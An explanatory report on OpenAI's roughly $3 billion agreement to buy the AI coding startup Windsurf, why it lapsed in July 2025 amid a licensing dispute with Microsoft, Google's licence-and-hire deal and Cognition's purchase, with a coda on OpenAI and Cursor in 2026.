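# OpenAI's $3 billion agreement to buy Windsurf and its collapse in July 2025

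## What OpenAI agreed to buy in May 2025

In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy Windsurf, a California startup whose software helps programmers write code, for about $3 billion. The deal fell through in July, when OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology.

Almost everything published about the terms comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. OpenAI declined to comment while the deal was alive.

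### Windsurf and its backers

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded Windsurf in Mountain View in June 2021, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is closing in on its biggest acquisition to date*. The two had been classmates at MIT. The company's legal name was Exafunction Inc., but customers knew it as Codeium until it became Windsurf in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) places the change shortly before the OpenAI offer.

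Some of the company's tools plugged into editors that programmers already used. Autocomplete suggested code as the user typed, and Search found code from a description in ordinary English. The more ambitious product was the Windsurf Editor, an AI coding editor, which is a program for writing software in which an AI model suggests, writes and changes code. Its main feature, Cascade, worked on a whole project at once, while older assistants worked line by line. AIwire (2025) noted that the editor could take actions inside the code as well as offer suggestions. Individuals could use the basic tools free. Paying customers got stronger autocomplete and a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Windsurf Acquisition Sends Shot Heard Around the AI World* describes this neutrality between the big model developers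 as part of the company's position in the market.

The company's valuation had risen quickly. Kleiner Perkins led a $65 million round in January 2024 at a valuation of $500 million, a figure SiliconANGLE's *Codeium reels in $65M for its AI-powered coding platform* (2024) attributes to Bloomberg. Seven months later, General Catalyst led a $150 million round, and Verdict's *OpenAI to acquire Windsurf for $3bn* (2025) gives the valuation as $1.25 billion. Greenoaks and Founders Fund were also shareholders. The company had raised $240 million in total by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI in talks to buy coding assistant startup* (2025).

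Microsoft had an interest in any such purchase because it was both OpenAI's partner and its competitor. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $13 billion in total by 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster*. Its subsidiary GitHub sold GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that was built on OpenAI's technology and competed directly with Windsurf. Both companies were already hedging. Microsoft had added Anthropic's model to Copilot in October 2024, and OpenAI had begun to work with other suppliers of computing infrastructure. Axios called the two "frenemies" and pointed out that their relationship mattered for antitrust. The US Federal Trade Commission might welcome the purchase as a new challenge to Copilot, or it might see a large company buying up a small one, and its view could depend on how closely it thought OpenAI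 and Microsoft were tied. The partnership also gave Microsoft a contractual claim to OpenAI's technology, which reportedly became an obstacle to the deal.

### Why OpenAI wanted an editor

OpenAI had its own coding product, Codex CLI, but released it only on April 16, 2025, the day Bloomberg first reported the Windsurf talks, so it had no established user base at that point. CLI stands for "command-line interface". The programmer types requests into a text terminal, and the tool passes them to OpenAI's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a way to make two new models, o3 and o4-mini, easier to use for coding. It works alongside a code editor rather than replacing it.

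Windsurf had both a code editor and users. *Why OpenAI wants Windsurf*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, ranked it second among editors designed around AI, at about a fifth the size of the leader, Cursor. Both editors build on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free and open-source editor, so programmers can switch between them and keep the same extensions and habits. Sacra argued that OpenAI could therefore draw users from Cursor by including Windsurf in its ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost $20 or $200 a month. It also argued that Windsurf would give OpenAI training data. Windsurf handled more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code edits a day. When a programmer accepts, rewrites or deletes a suggestion, that choice is a human judgment on the model's work, which developers can use to train later models.

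This is an outside analyst's reasoning, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The ease of switching is also a risk, since users can leave in an afternoon too. The data argument looks stronger, because a company that only supplies models to someone else's editor may never see what the programmer did with the answer.

OpenAI also had a more defensive reason, which the reporting supports but does not quite state. Popular code editors were winning programmers over with a competitor's model, and owning an editor would let OpenAI choose its default model. *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Connecticut, reported that Cursor had become popular in 2024 by drawing on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, coined the phrase "vibe coding" for directing an AI to write software. His post mentioned Cursor and Sonnet but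 no OpenAI model.

Cursor was OpenAI's first choice. The OpenAI Startup Fund had invested in the seed round of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in 2023. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI approached Anysphere in 2024 and again in 2025, during a new surge in Cursor's popularity. Neither approach led to a deal. One person said OpenAI met more than 20 companies in the field.

Sources differ on why Anysphere refused. AIwire attributed the refusal to price, while Garfinkle, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the company did not want to be bought "even by OpenAI". Both could be true, since a founder who prefers independence will usually name a price that no buyer accepts, but neither explanation rests on a public statement from Anysphere. The company had good alternatives to a sale. Its recurring revenue had passed $100 million a year by January 2025, more than a million people used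 Cursor every day by March, and it soon raised $900 million at a $9 billion valuation, three times what OpenAI would offer for Windsurf.

Cursor's later history shows why an editor's ownership mattered. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, ending a relationship of nearly four years, and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

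### How far the purchase got

The sale of a private company usually begins with a letter of intent, a signed outline of the purchase that usually leaves either side free to withdraw. The seller normally also agrees not to negotiate with other buyers for a fixed time, called an exclusivity period. That promise is binding even where the rest of the letter is not. During this period, the buyer inspects the company's accounts, contracts and code, and lawyers draft the final contract, often called a definitive agreement. Once both sides sign it, they must complete the purchase, subject to conditions such as regulatory approval. At closing, ownership passes and the buyer pays.

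On April 16, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Said to Be In Talks to Buy Windsurf* (2025) cited a source who said that the terms were not final and the talks could still fall apart. CNBC confirmed the talks with its own source. An early May report, reprinted as Commersant's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI reaches agreement to buy startup Windsurf for $3 billion*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company but the deal had not yet closed. Both companies declined to comment.

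On the day of that report, Mohan posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that no news of a deal came the next day. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in July that, as far as he could tell, neither company had ever formally announced the purchase. He called the interval "two months of radio silence" in *Why Google dismembered a promising AI coding startup* (Lee, 2025).

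Reporters use "agreed to buy" for both final contracts and letters of intent, so the phrase doesn't establish what OpenAI and Windsurf signed. OpenAI has confirmed that the $3 billion May deal had an exclusivity period. Its spokesperson told Fortune in July that this period had expired and that Windsurf was free to look elsewhere.

A more detailed account comes from a much weaker source, Telecomlive's *Why and how Microsoft may have ‘killed’ OpenAI’s $3 billion acquisition*, a short repost of press coverage. It mentions a signed letter of intent and "waterfall agreements" with investors. These set the order in which shareholders are paid from a sale and how much each class of shares gets. Investors would have had little reason to agree on those terms until a sale looked near, and the repost says an announcement was close in early May, which fits Mohan's post. But it relies on unnamed sources,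 and the original report has not been found. The letter is plausible, since an exclusivity period usually accompanies one, but the claim about investor agreements comes from a single source and remains unverified.

No report describes a signed final contract, and OpenAI's account of the ending makes one unlikely, because the end of a negotiating period would not free a seller from a final contract. The seller would have to wait for a termination date or find grounds to withdraw. Press descriptions of the deal varied. In July, Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) described the collapse of Windsurf's "agreement" with OpenAI, while The Information described "monthslong talks" that had ended. Both descriptions would fit a deal with a price and an outline but no binding contract.

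OpenAI and Windsurf never announced their deal and, on the evidence so far, never signed a definitive agreement. By contrast, when Cognition, another AI coding startup, bought what remained of Windsurf in July, the two companies announced the sale on the same day, and VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* described a signed "definitive agreement".

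### The price

Bloomberg reported a price of "about $3 billion". Axios, citing multiple sources, reported "more than $3 billion" and said most of it might be in OpenAI stock. Neither OpenAI nor Windsurf disclosed the split between stock and cash. A funding round in March 2025 had valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so even paying entirely in stock would have diluted its existing shareholders by about 1 percent.

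OpenAI's $3 billion offer was 2.4 times Windsurf's $1.25 billion valuation in its last completed funding round, in August 2024, but it was close to the valuations investors were discussing in 2025. *Codeium Eyes New Funding at $2.85B Valuation* (Bowden, 2025), citing TechCrunch, reported that the company was in talks in February to raise money at a $2.85 billion valuation, with Kleiner Perkins leading the round. OpenAI's offer was $150 million, or about 5 percent, higher. Bloomberg reported in May that the valuation under discussion was $3 billion, the same as OpenAI's price. Buyers of a whole company commonly pay more per share than investors who take a small stake, because they also get control. However, the funding round did not close, so the $2.85 billion valuation was still under negotiation and no one had invested at that price.

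The price looks steeper beside Windsurf's sales. Startups that sell subscriptions usually quote annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve, and for a company growing this fast the figure depends heavily on its date. Sacra put Windsurf's annualized revenue at about $40 million in February 2025. Tech Rundown, a newsletter, gave about $100 million while the talks with OpenAI were still under way. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, disclosed $82 million when his company bought the business in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025).

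| Annualized revenue | Date of the figure | Source | $3 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | February 2025 | Sacra | 75 |
| $100 million | about April 2025 | Tech Rundown | 30 |
| $82 million | July 2025 | SiliconANGLE | about 37 |

The $100 million figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, because it would mean that revenue rose by 150 percent in about two months and then fell by almost a fifth before July. That could happen, or the newsletter may have counted something different, but the buyer's figure deserves more weight. The multiple of 75 that many articles repeated in May relied on a revenue figure that was too low. AIwire was still using $40 million in the middle of that month, when the figure was about three months old. If revenue grew steadily from $40 million in February to $82 million in July, it was about $60 million when Bloomberg reported the agreement,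 and OpenAI was offering around 50 times annualized revenue. This rough interpolation brings the multiple close to Cursor's, which Sacra put at 50 times revenue on a forward-looking basis.

Bloomberg also described the deal as OpenAI's largest acquisition to date. CNBC reported that earlier purchases, such as the database company Rockset and the video collaboration startup Multi, were much smaller, in a story NBC Connecticut carried as *OpenAI in talks to pay about $3 billion*, although OpenAI had not disclosed what it paid for them. Bloomberg's description held for about two weeks, until OpenAI announced on May 21 that it would buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Fortune's *OpenAI sees visions of Jony Ive* (2025) gave the price as almost $6.5 billion, and NBC DFW's *OpenAI is buying iPhone designer Jony Ive's AI devices startup* as about $6.4 billion,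 all in stock. Both totals include a 23 percent stake in io that OpenAI already held. TheWrap's *OpenAI Teams With iPhone Designer Jony Ive in $6.5 Billion Deal* put the new equity at $5 billion, still well above the offer for Windsurf.

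## The dispute over whether Microsoft would get Windsurf's technology

### How the 2023 contract reached Windsurf

The dispute began with a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, to which Windsurf was not a party. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, each time with an agreement about technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described what these agreements gave Microsoft when he testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against both companies. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use its technology and bring it to market, although OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology too. Such an IP licence lets one company use another's intellectual property, such as code, models and methods, without owning it.

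Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* reported in June 2025 that the companies' most recent agreement, signed in 2023, gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything it gained through acquisitions. The two companies would have to negotiate any exception, usually called a carve-out. Axios paraphrased the access term without quoting the contract or naming a source.

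While Windsurf was independent, Microsoft had no claim on its code. At closing, OpenAI would become the owner, and the code would fall under the licence along with the rest of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI would therefore be paying about $3 billion for a coding product while the owner of GitHub Copilot, its direct competitor, gained the right to use the technology inside it. That right had years to run. The Information reported that Microsoft's access lasted through 2030, according to Runtime's *What is Microsoft going to do with OpenAI?*

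### What Microsoft would have received

The press accounts do not reproduce the contract's definitions, so how much of Windsurf the licence would have covered can only be inferred. The best guide is how the licence worked for OpenAI's own technology. Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had been studying the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. People at both companies told Semafor that Microsoft had rights to products once OpenAI officially launched them, but could not look at experimental research. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

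By that standard, Microsoft could probably have obtained the source code of the Windsurf Editor and Cascade, any models Windsurf had trained itself, and its methods for finding the relevant parts of a large project. Windsurf already sold these products, so a limit on unfinished research would not have protected them. Some of the code would have been of little use to Microsoft, since the editor builds on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code.

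The licence would not have given Microsoft Windsurf's engineers, its customers or their subscriptions. The brand would probably have stayed with OpenAI, because technology licences do not normally include the right to trade under the other company's name. OpenAI also could not have passed on Anthropic's Claude models, which Windsurf offered but did not own. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have received the data on how programmers responded to suggestions. Sacra considered this data one of the main attractions of the purchase, but much of it was customers' code, and Windsurf's promises to those customers would have limited what anyone could share.

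The licence may also have been narrower in practice than "all of OpenAI's technology" suggests. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* cites a person with knowledge of the partnership who said that OpenAI did not count product and user interface details as IP, and did not have to share a product until it was finished. This person described OpenAI handing things over as late as possible, so that Microsoft could announce a product at the same time but would struggle to build the same thing. Microsoft also kept asking OpenAI to explain technology that Microsoft already had. If this single anonymous account is right, OpenAI could have slowed Microsoft's access to later versions of Windsurf, but not to the version on sale at closing.

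### The standoff of June 2025

About six weeks after Bloomberg reported the agreement, the purchase still had not closed. On June 16, 2025, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were at a "standoff" over the terms of the deal. According to the Journal passage, which M.G. Siegler quoted in *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*, Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's IP and sold a competing coding product, and OpenAI did not want it to have Windsurf's IP too. According to Runtime, The Information had also reported that OpenAI wanted to keep the technology from Microsoft.

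In a joint statement to the Journal, the two companies called their partnership productive and said they were optimistic about the continuing talks. The full text, carried in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior*, does not mention Windsurf or the licence, so it does not confirm what the Journal had reported about Windsurf.

According to Axios, OpenAI had been suggesting that both companies might avoid "regulatory headaches" if Microsoft had no access to Windsurf, given that Microsoft already owned GitHub. Presumably, even a regulator that welcomed the purchase might object if Microsoft, which owned Copilot, also received Windsurf's code, because the deal would then look more like two competitors pooling their technology. Microsoft had reason to care because the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation into it in 2024.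 ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* also noted that Microsoft's access could draw regulators' attention to the deal.

The argument has some force, but it also served OpenAI's commercial interest. Microsoft could have addressed the concern without giving up its contractual right, by promising regulators that the Copilot team would not see Windsurf's code. OpenAI's warning about regulators was also awkward because, according to the Journal, its own executives had discussed making an antitrust complaint against Microsoft.

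Microsoft did not publicly argue for keeping its access to Windsurf's technology, so its reasons have to be inferred from its general position. Nadella testified in 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and that Microsoft had negotiated the best deal it could for its shareholders. Exempting Windsurf from the licence would have meant giving up part of what Microsoft had paid for, and it would have set a precedent. If OpenAI could keep acquired technology outside the licence, it could buy companies in any field where it wanted to compete with Microsoft, and the licence would cover less and less of what OpenAI sold.

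Microsoft had little reason to make the concession without getting something in return. It wanted to extend its IP rights beyond 2030, and OpenAI needed its consent to a corporate restructuring. Siegler argued in *An OpenAI Acquisition Turns Into a Google 'Hackqusition'* that Microsoft used Windsurf as leverage in the wider talks over these issues, citing unnamed reports from the preceding weeks. This is a reasonable reading of Microsoft's incentives, but it does not appear in the Journal passage he had quoted in June.

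### Who objected

In the Journal's account, OpenAI resisted giving Microsoft Windsurf's technology, but later accounts attributed the objection to Windsurf. In July, The Information cited two people familiar with the company's discussions who said Windsurf's team had raised concerns about how its product would fit into the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement. According to Windows Central's summary, Business Insider reported that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, did not want Microsoft to have access to his company's technology.

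These accounts are compatible. Windsurf could object, but it had no contract with Microsoft, so only OpenAI could ask for a carve-out. Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* reports that Windsurf's executives raised the problem and OpenAI then took it to Microsoft. Thurrott gives no source for this sequence, but it would explain why the accounts differ. People close to the OpenAI–Microsoft talks would have seen OpenAI make the request, while people close to Windsurf would have seen where the objection started. OpenAI was also about to pay for the technology, so it had its own reason to object and may not have needed prompting.

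It is less obvious why Windsurf's leaders would care what happened to the code after they sold it, and Siegler found this puzzling given that they were about to receive $3 billion. The form of payment may explain their concern. Axios had reported that most of the price might be in OpenAI stock. If so, the sellers would still have had a financial interest in how well Windsurf did against Copilot. Mohan and his engineers would presumably also have kept building the product while Microsoft could study their work. None of them has explained the objection publicly.

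It matters who objected to Microsoft getting Windsurf's technology. If OpenAI objected, it could have changed its mind and bought Windsurf anyway, but that would not have saved the deal if Mohan objected strongly enough to refuse.

### Whether Microsoft refused a carve-out

Many articles say Microsoft turned OpenAI down. Thurrott writes that Microsoft "refused to authorize the transaction" and "shot down" the acquisition because Windsurf competed with its products. Siegler writes that Microsoft did not want to grant the carve-out. Neither cites a document or a person who took part in the talks.

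The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information is the closest thing to original reporting, and it is more cautious. It says that OpenAI "was unable to secure an exception for Windsurf". This could equally mean that Microsoft refused outright, that it set terms OpenAI would not accept, or that the request was still pending when time ran out. The Journal's word, "standoff", is consistent with all three.

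While the purchase was still pending, however, Windows Central reported that Microsoft had agreed to it and was even willing to leave Windsurf's IP out of the new partnership agreement. The article gives no clear source for this. It mentions Business Insider in the next sentence, but as the source for Mohan's objection, so the claim deserves no more weight than the unsourced statements that Microsoft refused.

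The reports may conflict less than they seem to. Windows Central refers to the *new* agreement, which the companies were still negotiating. Microsoft could have been willing to exclude Windsurf as part of a complete settlement, but not separately beforehand. OpenAI would then have had an offer in principle but no exception it could show to Windsurf. This is an inference, but it accounts for both the reported willingness and the missing exception, and it fits Microsoft's incentives, since Microsoft wanted other things from the same negotiation.

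Thurrott reports that OpenAI also asked for an exception for io, the hardware startup it agreed to buy in May, and that Microsoft accepted because it had no plans to make AI devices for consumers. The timing is somewhat doubtful, because OpenAI's announcement of its October 2025 contract with Microsoft lists the exclusion of consumer hardware among the new terms. Microsoft may have granted this informally in the spring, but the announcement suggests that even this easier exception became part of the general settlement.

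### Whether Microsoft could veto the purchase

The licence gave Microsoft a right to use what OpenAI owned, but no say in what OpenAI bought. Siegler concluded that OpenAI did not need permission, though he also wrote that Microsoft "effectively killed" the deal. However, court filings in Musk's lawsuit later showed that Microsoft had considerable rights besides the licence.

GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of those filings, found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that listed "Major Decisions" requiring investors' approval. They included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, the outside investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, weighted by how much money each had put in. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive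 who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that these rights covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so Microsoft still held them that year.

It is unclear whether Microsoft's approval rights covered the purchase of Windsurf. "Any merger" may mean only a merger of OpenAI itself with another company. But lawyers often carry out an acquisition by merging the target into a subsidiary of the buyer, and a broad definition could include that. At the 2026 trial, Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft had held effective approval rights over what GeekWire's report called "major corporate transactions". Piedmont Exedra described a right to take part in major decisions that affected Microsoft's ability to sell OpenAI's technology. The Windsurf purchase might have qualified under either description, because it would have been OpenAI's largest acquisition to date and Windsurf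 competed with Copilot.

Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. If so, either OpenAI never submitted the Windsurf purchase for approval or Microsoft did not turn it down. Microsoft had an interest in this answer, because Musk's lawyers were trying to show that it controlled OpenAI. Nadella likewise told jurors that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Still, Wetter was under oath, and no report of the Windsurf talks describes a rejected request. His answer does not rule out a delay, and it may not cover a carve-out, since declining to amend a licence is different from withholding approval for a transaction.

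Reporters have not established that Microsoft blocked the deal, and it probably did not veto it. The licence did not prevent OpenAI from completing the purchase and sharing the technology with Microsoft. OpenAI would have lost some of its advantage over Copilot, but it would still have gained the engineers, the customers and a finished editor. It could also have kept asking for a carve-out afterwards, although Microsoft might have seen the code by then.

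That course required Windsurf's agreement, and the available evidence suggests Windsurf had not signed a definitive contract, so Mohan could refuse to sign one if he would not accept Microsoft's access. OpenAI's other option was to wait for a new contract with Microsoft that excluded Windsurf, but its exclusivity period with Windsurf ended in July, and it did not complete the Microsoft contract until October 28.

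## How the deal lapsed in July 2025, and the explanations offered

### July 11 to July 14

On the afternoon of Friday, July 11, 2025, Fortune published OpenAI's confirmation that its exclusivity period with Windsurf had expired, but gave no date for the expiry. The same story reported that Google had made a deal with Windsurf. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that "top AI coding talent" from Windsurf would join Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, to work on agentic coding, in which an AI system carries out programming tasks with little supervision. Windsurf's founders, Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, said they were excited to join. They had therefore already agreed to leave by the time the public learned that OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate had ended.

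Google made a licence-and-hire deal with Windsurf instead of buying the company. It hired Mohan, Chen and a small group of research and development staff to work at DeepMind, and licensed some of Windsurf's technology.

Google confirmed the hiring and said it was not taking a stake, but declined to discuss the financial terms, according to Bloomberg Law. The reported price of about $2.4 billion comes from unnamed sources. In *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, Cai, Hu and Lamba cited one person who described the whole sum as licence fees, while Bloomberg's sources said it covered both the licence and the talent. The difference affects who got the money, because licence fees go to the company and can then reach all its shareholders, whereas payments for talent can go straight to the people Google hired.

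The person who spoke to Cai and colleagues also said the licence was non-exclusive and gave Google no control over Windsurf. Windsurf could therefore keep using its technology, license it to others or sell it. It also kept its editor, customers and most of its staff. A source told Fortune that it would continue as an independent startup.

Windsurf remained independent for one weekend. On Monday, July 14, Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced a definitive agreement to buy what was left of the company. Because Google's licence was non-exclusive, Cognition could buy the technology that Google had just paid to use. Cognition renamed the Windsurf editor Devin Desktop in June 2026.

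### What the expiry changed

Once an exclusivity period ends, the seller can negotiate and sign with anyone, but the buyer's offer stays open unless the buyer withdraws it or the letter of intent sets an end date. The two sides often extend the period if they are close to a final contract.

The expiry explains how Windsurf was able to sign with Google, but not why the sale was still unfinished after about two months or why Windsurf did not give OpenAI longer. In practice, Google's deal ended OpenAI's chance of buying the company it had bid for, because the founders and part of the research team had gone to a competitor that could also use the technology. OpenAI could still have tried to buy the rest, as Cognition did.

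An extension would have needed Windsurf's consent, and Garfinkle's story does not mention whether OpenAI asked for one. If OpenAI asked and Windsurf refused, Windsurf ended the deal. If OpenAI let the date pass without asking, it had probably lost interest or given up hope of settling with Microsoft in time. The story paraphrases OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the expiry left Windsurf free to pursue other options, which is compatible with both explanations.

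### Why two months were not enough

The dispute over Microsoft's licence, which would have covered technology OpenAI acquired, is the best-supported explanation for the delay. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute on June 16, 25 days before the Google deal. The report is more credible because it came before the agreement failed, and people who explain a failed deal afterwards have a reason to blame a third party. The Information, with its own sources, later described the same obstacle. OpenAI's statement to Fortune mentioned only the expiry, so it neither supports nor contradicts either report.

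OpenAI could have bought Windsurf and accepted Microsoft's access, so the dispute would have ended the deal only if OpenAI or Windsurf found that outcome unacceptable, or if Windsurf tired of waiting for a better one.

Anonymous accounts had already described Windsurf's leaders as unwilling to let Microsoft have their technology. In July, Mohan and Chen joined Google, which also got a licence to Windsurf's code, so they were willing to work for a large AI developer and to let a large company use the code. Any reluctance must have been about OpenAI, its terms or its partner, Microsoft. An objection to Microsoft fits well, because under the Google deal the founders would be working for the company that held the licence, and Microsoft would get nothing.

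The founders' choice of Google is consistent with the reported objection but does not confirm it, because they would have acted the same way if they had no strong feelings about Microsoft and only wanted a deal that would close.

### What waiting cost Windsurf

Delay hurt Windsurf because its product depended on models from OpenAI's competitors. In early June 2025, about a month after Bloomberg reported the OpenAI agreement, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at greater length. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

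Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but too little to meet demand. It removed direct access to these models for free users and people trying out its paid plan. To keep using them, these users had to enter their own API key, a code that bills usage to their account with the model's supplier. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and promoted it as an alternative.

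Windsurf also said it had not received direct access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude 4, at launch and still lacked it in June. Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have had access from the first day, according to The American Bazaar.

In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, Windsurf said it had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude and had always been willing to pay for the capacity. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf".

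Anthropic first said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", as quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest. At a TechCrunch conference that week, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was the reported sale to OpenAI, and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic expected new infrastructure from Amazon to ease.

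The capacity shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. Cursor, Devin and Copilot used the same capacity and also competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, but OpenAI was expected to buy only Windsurf. The Decoder suggested another possible motive, that Anthropic wanted to keep data generated by Claude from reaching OpenAI through Windsurf.

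The loss in Windsurf's value is harder to measure. The DeepLearning.AI digest says Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the older Claude models, which suggests less damage than The Decoder's account does. Cognition disclosed annualized revenue of $82 million in July, about twice Sacra's estimate for February, so paying customers had not left in large numbers. But that figure would not show a loss of free users, who were the ones who had lost direct access.

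OpenAI had less reason than most buyers to be put off by the prospect of Windsurf without Claude, because it had its own models to offer in the editor. Windsurf might lose users to Cursor, but most of what OpenAI wanted from the purchase would still be there. Google reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a small team and a licence, which also suggests that much of the company's value had survived.

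The cut probably had more effect on Windsurf's willingness to wait. Windsurf was losing a supplier because of OpenAI but did not yet have OpenAI's money, and it could not look for another buyer until the exclusivity period ended. Each week of talks between OpenAI and Microsoft prolonged that position. This is an inference from the timing, and Garfinkle's account of the collapse does not mention Anthropic.

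### OpenAI and Cursor in 2026

A year later, OpenAI threatened to do something similar to Cursor by withdrawing its models. It gave notice two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026.

OpenAI said it distrusted SpaceX because of two earlier incidents. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies had since become part of SpaceX. OpenAI also had a deadline, because its contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. Competition would have been another obvious motive, since SpaceX develops the Grok models, but OpenAI did not cite it.

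Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice, acting on reports of a purchase that had not closed. OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor, then gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, the longest its contract provided, but said it would not supply new models during that time.

Cursor was also less exposed. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, but Cursor had alternatives. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had helped SpaceX's AI business build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext.

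Anthropic was thus expanding its supply to an editor owned by a competing AI developer, after declining to do the same for Windsurf. However, Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX, and its objection in 2025 seems to have been to OpenAI in particular.

OpenAI extended its proposed November 12 deadline for cutting Cursor off, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family and that, according to OpenAI, the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also describes the agreement as a reversal of the August plan.

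So a supplier that withdraws may later return, even if it has fought the other company in court. But SpaceX already owned Cursor and could make promises about how it would use OpenAI's models. In June 2025 Windsurf could not make such promises to Anthropic on behalf of OpenAI, which had not yet bought Windsurf.

### Whether Google made a better offer

Accounts differ on whether Google's offer broke up the OpenAI deal or came after it had failed. Garfinkle wrote that Google's deal upended OpenAI's offer once the exclusivity period had expired. Bloomberg reported that the OpenAI deal collapsed first. Shibu (2025), in *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*, also wrote that Windsurf turned to Google after the OpenAI deal fell apart, but that article relies on Bloomberg and isn't independent evidence of the order.

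The date OpenAI's exclusivity expired is not known. It would help show whether Google and Windsurf negotiated while Windsurf was still bound to OpenAI, though no evidence has emerged that they did. If exclusivity ended a week or more before July 11, Google had time to make an offer from scratch. If it ended that day, the two companies must have either moved extraordinarily fast for a deal of this size or started talking before it expired.

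Google's reported price was $600 million, or 20 percent, lower than OpenAI's, but the two offers were for different things. OpenAI would have bought the whole company and might have paid mostly in stock. Google left Windsurf's shareholders with a business they could still sell, and they sold it to Cognition three days later. Whether they did better than they would have under OpenAI's offer depends on what Cognition paid and how much of Google's money went to the people it hired.

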